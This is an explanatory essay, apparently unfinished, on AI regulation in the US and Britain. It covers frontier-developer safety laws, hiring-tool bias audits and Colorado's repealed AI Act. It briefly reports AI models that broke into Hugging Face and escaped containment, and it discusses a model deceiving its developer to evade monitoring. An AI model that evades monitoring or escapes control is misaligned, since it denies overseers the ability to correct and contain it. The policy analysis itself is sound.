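Responsibility for the accord passed to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported its creation in early October under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. On 3 December, officials from the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. The White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where reports in September had named xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

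| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord |

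The dates make the accord more precise than it was in September, and a company that misses one will have to explain itself to the White House or to journalists. The dates are still voluntary, and Stan points out that none of them obliges the auditors to finish their work. The last item is weaker still, because the White House said that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

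The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. This could work well if the auditors help raise the standards, or badly if a company uses the month to settle on controls it already knows will pass. In January, outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will learn what the auditor concluded only if the company chooses to publish it.

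## State laws that make developers' safety promises enforceable

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write safety frameworks, publish them and follow them. Three American states have since turned much of that promise into law for the largest developers. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. Companies still write the frameworks themselves, but in California a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or lying about following it.

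### From Seoul to Sacramento

Sixteen companies initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each agreed to assess the severe risks of its models, define the point at which those risks would become intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that point. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The frameworks setting this out were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

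No regulator could enforce these commitments. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory ones, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Four developers had already agreed at the previous summit to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

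California's legislators first tried a much stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry, and commissioned an expert report on what to do instead. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

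### The company writes the promise and the state enforces it

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer counts as a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

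All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. The definition covers only cases where a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

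California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, but it does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which tests a company must run. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that an outside group will test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons before release. If it skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would have risked only criticism. Falsely claiming that the test had taken place would be a second violation, because the law bans materially false statements about a framework unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

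The developer could also remove the promise without anyone's approval, even a commitment like Anthropic's promise to pause. It would have to publish the changed framework within 30 days, with a justification. California also left out the toughest part of the Seoul text, since SB 53 does not require a company to hold back a model it cannot make safe unless the company's own framework does. The risk of a fine, like the risk of a shareholder suit, gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

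*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the design because it produces evidence for later rules, easing a dilemma much like Collingridge's. SB 53 lets companies choose their methods, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies information to check them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

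New York passed a harsher law and then rewrote it to resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

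The table below compares the two laws. It draws on the statute in AGORA's archive, an analysis by the California Legislature and the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
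| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

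Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses in both states cover only large developers. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office doesn't judge whether the model is safe. Large developers pay the office's costs, so its budget depends less on the legislature than most regulators' budgets do.

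Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring outside audits in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such duty in any state. CSIS recounts that California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, and that New York's dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. In most other respects, SB 315 resembles the other two laws, with a published framework, risk assessments and incident reports.

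### What SB 53 has done so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. That could mean companies are complying, the attorney general has not looked closely, or a case is under way. Outsiders have little evidence for telling which, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027.

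The law's first serious test was the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The law did not apply mostly because of how it defines a "critical safety incident". A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

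Legislators had narrowed that definition late in the process. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, the final changes included limiting some categories of incident to those that cause harm. New York copied the resulting definition almost word for word, so its law will have the same gap, and its 72-hour reporting deadline will not apply to a similar break-in. But the definition limits only what companies must report. California could still bring a case against OpenAI if the company had promised in its framework to contain models during tests and had failed to do so.

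OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request is some evidence that the company did not find the existing duties very burdensome.

### Does a $1 million fine deter anyone?

A company that cares only about money gains from breaking a rule when

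*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is what it gains from the breach, *p* is the chance of being caught and penalised, and *F* is the penalty. To deter the breach, the penalty has to be larger than *G* divided by *p*. If half of all breaches come to light, for example, the penalty must be more than twice the gain.

New York's maximum first fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, or 18 hours of sales, for a company just above the $500 million threshold. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, or less than an hour of sales. Suppose this larger company could gain $6 million, about 3% of a week's revenue, by skipping a promised outside test and launching a model a week early. The next table shows the effect of different maximum penalties, including the EU AI Act's cap of 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models.

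| Maximum penalty | Amount | Expected penalty if *p* is 50% | Chance of being caught needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | None is high enough |
| Original RAISE Act, first violation | $10 million | $5 million | Over 60% |
| Original RAISE Act, later violation | $30 million | $15 million | Over 20% |
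| AI Act, 3% of turnover | $300 million | $150 million | Over 2% |

The current state fines are too small to deter this breach, even if the state caught every offender. New York's original fine for a first violation would also have been too small unless the state caught most offenders. A percentage fine grows with the company, so it could still deter the breach if the regulator missed far more cases. These fines are maximums, and a real fine could be much lower. However, a court could treat one decision as several violations, for instance if a company skipped the test, hid this in its published report and repeated the claim elsewhere.

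The chance that a developer is caught breaking its promises depends largely on auditors and employees, and legislators weakened the provisions for both. California's late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS. The annual audits in Illinois, which begin in 2028, could therefore deter violations more than a somewhat larger fine would.

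A company caught breaking its safety rules could lose customers and face lawsuits as well as fines. If exposure cost the same company 1% of its annual revenue, or $100 million, in lost customers, a 6% chance of being caught would be enough to make the expected loss greater than the gain from the breach. New York's law doesn't let private citizens sue over a violation, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, and an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would help plaintiffs or investors who already have a claim.

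The $1 million fine therefore probably matters less than the public case that precedes it, so secrecy weakens enforcement. Under SB 53, a company must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but late amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure, so customers cannot punish the company for the risks it reports.

### Objections to state laws

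Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to so many states making their own rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He warned that a "patchwork" of costly local policies would hold the United States back in its competition with China, and argued that two state capitals should not dictate national policy.

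Most pending bills never pass, however, and the count covers every kind of AI law. For frontier models, the patchwork is small. California and New York use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. A company could meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Both states also allow their agencies to accept a federal reporting scheme at least as strict as their own. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, goes further and presents state AI laws as evidence of what Americans want. The patchwork could still grow, since Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own, and Illinois has already added a duty that California and New York rejected.

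The objection also has a constitutional form. American courts have long held that states may not place excessive burdens on trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that proposals in California and New York risked doing this, because their costs outside the state would far outweigh the local benefits. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, before either law reached its present form. The argument is weaker against the versions that passed, because a developer that already publishes a framework for its own reasons will spend little more to publish it for California. Annual audits, however, would give a challenger in Illinois a stronger case.

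Other critics think the duties are too weak to matter. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking for standards set by "the government, not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires leading companies to keep doing what they already do will not make them much safer.

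It can still affect a company that would otherwise publish nothing, and it makes a false safety claim riskier for every company. Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should be followed by further measures. They want California to build up independent evaluation, ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. The complaint that the laws are weak seems better supported than the complaint that they cause confusion, because a company can follow all three at once while doing little that it had not already chosen to do.

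### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can override state law in areas it regulates, a power known as pre-emption. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states whose laws his administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace state rules.

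Members of Congress then proposed some federal regulation in exchange for pre-empting state laws. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would pre-empt state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

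None of these became law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer but did not reach a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, was still arguing for a single national rulebook, although the industry had lost fights over pre-emption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

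The case for pre-emption depends on what would replace the state laws. A strong federal statute with an adequately staffed regulator could protect people in all 50 states, including the many with no frontier law. But if Congress set a weak standard and barred states from exceeding it, it would cancel Illinois's audits and prevent any state from closing the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. States could then continue experiments like Illinois's, but companies would not get the uniform rules they want.

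### What Congress could make binding

By early December 2026, three serious proposals for regulating frontier models were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would leave to the companies.

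Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would require independent organisations to verify models, which the six companies in September's Joint Commitment have only promised to arrange. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed required audits. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop. Google and Microsoft had similarly agreed with the European Commission on principles and then disagreed with it over the AI Act's clauses.

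The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, even if their own frameworks allowed the release. Independent organisations would do the verification under this bill too.

The SAFE AI Act would take the most decisions away from companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor it, making it the only one of the three with support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. Testing before internal use matters because a check only before public release could have missed the models that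 broke into Hugging Face.

The bill would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could let the center ban fully automated AI research. Neither state laws nor the voluntary commitments made since Seoul give a public authority such control over the pace of development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said the bill would include civil penalties so that safety "never depends on a company's promise".

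It is still a discussion draft, and the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of all three proposals will probably have to start again in the next one. If the SAFE AI Act became law, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act's duties would begin only 18 months later. Until then, the state laws would remain the main binding rules written for frontier developers in the United States.

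## New York City's hiring law and Colorado's AI Act

New York City and Colorado were among the first American governments to pass binding rules on hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use such software to publish a yearly bias audit, but few have published one. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending, housing and health care as well as jobs, but repealed it two years later, before its requirements took effect.

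### How a bias audit works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one.

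The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The next step is to compare each rate with the highest one:

*impact ratio* = *selection rate of a group* ÷ *selection rate of the most selected group*

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, included an example in its rules. These are some of its figures:

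| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84, so the tool selected them at a rate 16% below that of white applicants. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Every group in the table has a ratio of at least 0.8.

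Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of race and sex, and in the city's example one of these falls below the four-fifths threshold. The tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so the figure is weak evidence of bias. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it means the published results can omit the smallest groups.

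Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could comply by publishing that figure, although it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws. Illinois, by contrast, prohibits the discriminatory effect itself. New York's council expected publicity to make applicants avoid biased tools and employers stop buying them.

A good ratio can also be misleading. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Suppose, for example, that 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the office job. Each group has an overall selection rate of 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.00,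 but the ratio for Black applicants to the office job is only 0.67. New York's rules call for separate figures by race and sex, but not by job.

### Why so few employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were following the law (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked everything the students found, and the non-profit Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the team had missed anything.

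Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about a tool, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer that uses no such tool has nothing to audit. Others may have used a tool but decided that the law did not cover it, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students could not find it. Employers could also have sent their notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law.

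The sample was also limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which could have inflated the share found to have audits.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the definition of a covered tool. The council's text applies to software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. The department's final rules, adopted in April 2023, narrowed this to three situations. An employer is covered if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the software's score, 40% on an interview and 20% on references needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh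 the interview, but an employer that gives the same software's score a weight of 50% does.

Only the employer knows what weight it gives the score, and it doesn't have to justify its answer to anyone unless the city investigates. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer named White, who said that several clients put their audits aside after the final rules came out, reasoning that their staff were involved enough in the decisions. Consumer Reports emailed the employers in the Cornell study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

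Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, though it is possible that nearly all the tools employers used met it. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell study began.

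Publishing such a report gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but an employer would pay that only if the city caught it and sought a fine for every day. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client with a poor ratio not to publish.

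This loophole is mostly a problem with how New York drafted its law. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and requiring every audit to be filed in one public repository. Neither change would be technically difficult. But hard law also has a more general weakness, because a rule with penalties has to define what it covers, and companies will pay lawyers to find ways to fall outside the definition. Voluntary principles avoid this problem, but employers are free to ignore them.

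The law did have some effect. It produced public audits that probably would not otherwise exist, and one employer told the researchers it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Nobody can tell whether applicants there now face less discrimination, partly because the law does not require employers to report how the tools compare with their human recruiters.

### One violation or 17

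In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

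Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors and the public posting of results. No tribunal has ruled on them. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same numbers. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that use a tool and publish nothing.

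The department relied mainly on complaints, and these rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, it sent 75% of their calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. It told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it from doing more. But a small number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when the helpline misdirects most calls and many applicants never learn that software rejected them.

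Sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's staff concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but seldom used. The law's text supports the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and does not mention complaints. The department's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, at least in consumer cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

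The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it resisted some of the most important ones, and would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

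Enforcement may be changing under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. His commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, set out in the autumn of 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale now advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Better inspectors could catch the kinds of problem the department missed in those 32 companies. They would have a harder time with an employer that gives its software 40% of the weight, unless the council or the department changes the definition.

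Weak enforcement counts against hard law to some extent, because inspectors cost money every year and a legislature can pass a statute without paying for them. An unenforced law works much like a voluntary code, and may be worse if applicants believe the city is protecting them. But a new commissioner can start enforcing a neglected law without asking the council to pass another one. Levine would not have had that option if New York had only published a principle of fair hiring.

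### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, targeted discrimination itself. It required both the developers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that used them to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and means the care a sensible company would have taken in the same position. An employer that tested its software and corrected the problems it found might therefore comply even if some bias remained.

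Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the more specific duties that came with it. Companies had to assess the impact of high-risk uses, run a risk-management programme, give people notices and explanations, and tell the attorney general about discrimination they knew of or could reasonably foresee. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

The argument for such a duty is that it applies before anyone is harmed. The employer and the vendor can see thousands of decisions, so they are far better placed to notice a pattern than a rejected applicant, who sees only one. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) stresses that the act covered access to work, health care, education and housing, where a wrong decision can do lasting damage.

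Business groups objected to the act's cost and vagueness. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), many also feared that lawyers would use its ambiguities to bring private lawsuits, even though it gave individuals no right to sue. Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

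Colorado's legislators failed to agree on a revision of the AI Act in the regular session of 2025. In a special session later that year, after several competing bills had died, they only postponed its start to 30 June 2026. The European Union soon postponed its own high-risk rules too, but it kept most of them, whereas Colorado dropped most of its rules.

### From postponement to repeal

In the spring of 2026, xAI challenged the act in federal court. On 24 April the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel, a legal news site, describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that provisions intended to promote diversity classified people by protected characteristics and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement.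 Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending.

The legislature then passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, had sponsored both acts. He told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time.

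The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal more than it caused it, since the governor had been asking for changes for two years. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, such as those behind the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own. A bipartisan committee had also recommended the changes.

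SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to automated technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | None, though other discrimination laws apply |
| Impact assessments | Required every year | Not required |
| Before a decision | Notice to the person affected | Notice to the person affected |
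| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, up to $20,000 per violation |
| Start date | February 2026, then 30 June 2026; never applied | 1 January 2027 |

Until 2030, companies will generally have 60 days to correct a violation before Colorado can penalise them, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated, as 葉安庭 explains in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見* (SUN MEDIA, Taiwan, 2026).

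Colorado's 2024 act required companies to look for discrimination and prevent it, while the new one mostly gives people rights after a decision has gone against them. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift of attention from the technology to its results, but "retreat" seems the better word for the loss of the earlier duty. A human reviewer may correct one unfair rejection without noticing that the software treats a whole group worse. Still, the new act is binding law and will give rejected applicants in Colorado rights that no ethics framework could guarantee.

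Colorado's act may also cover more hiring tools than New York's law. An output counts if it plays more than a trivial part in the decision, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending people. The employer that gives its software 40% of the weight would therefore probably be covered. Coverage depends largely on how the attorney general defines "trivial", and his office asked the public to comment on both a low and a high threshold.

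Business and advocacy groups are still arguing over these details. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asks for a narrower test of material influence and at least 12 months between the final rules and the duties they create. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind the office later, and that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. Both complaints are reasonable, particularly when the final rules may appear only weeks before they apply. But businesses have already gained a delay of almost a year from the original start date and a much lighter law. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger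 rules at the same stage.

### Repeal, and the power of the courts

Colorado's reversal is a harder problem for supporters of hard law than New York's loophole, because better drafting might not have prevented it, since any legislature can repeal what it has passed. Legislators allow a long gap between signing and start date so that companies can prepare, but in Colorado the gap also gave opponents two years to organise while nobody was yet benefiting from the act. Companies that prepared early spent money on duties that never applied.

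Repealing the act was still harder than dropping a voluntary pledge. Google had dropped its pledge in a day, while opponents of the Colorado act needed two years and votes in both chambers, and they ended up with another binding law. The episode suggests that legislators should not pass a broad duty before there is enough political support to keep it. It is weaker evidence against binding duties in general.

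American courts can also strike down a law that a legislature wants to keep. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez considered two California laws passed in 2024 against deceptive AI-generated content, or deepfakes, about elections. The first restricted people from distributing such content. He blocked most of it in October 2024 and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the constitutional right to free speech. The second required large online platforms to remove or label deepfakes. He struck it down, also in August 2025, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

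A company can decline to follow a voluntary principle, so it doesn't need to ask a judge to strike it down. The risk of a law being struck down also depends on what it regulates. California restricted political speech, which American courts protect more strongly than almost anything else, whereas a rule about hiring resembles employment laws that courts have upheld for decades. In Colorado, the judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides, and the legislature repealed the act before any court had decided whether it was constitutional.

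## Britain's five principles without a statute

Britain has no general AI law. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper with five principles and asked regulators to apply them under the laws they already enforced. Labour took office in July 2024 and promised a statute for the most powerful models, but has not introduced one. In September 2026 a committee of MPs and peers concluded that existing law does not protect people's rights well enough.

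### Five principles and at least 13 regulators

The white paper asked regulators to promote:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

None of the five principles binds a company. Each regulator interprets them for its own field, so the data protection regulator considers fairness in the use of personal information, and the Financial Conduct Authority considers it in banking. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none is dedicated to it.

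Ministers feared that rigid legislation would discourage innovation and soon be out of date. They also thought that the risk of AI depends on its use, which a specialist regulator understands better than a general one. They expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but no government has done so.

Lord Harper, who served in the government that designed the model, still defended it in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He opposes a single AI regulator and wants existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation. However, the law requires many regulators to consider growth but none to consider the principles. Lord Holmes, another Conservative peer, campaigns for an AI bill. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026), he objects that organisations can follow the principles only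 in part or ignore them, and that some uses of AI have no competent regulator.

### The law that already applies to AI

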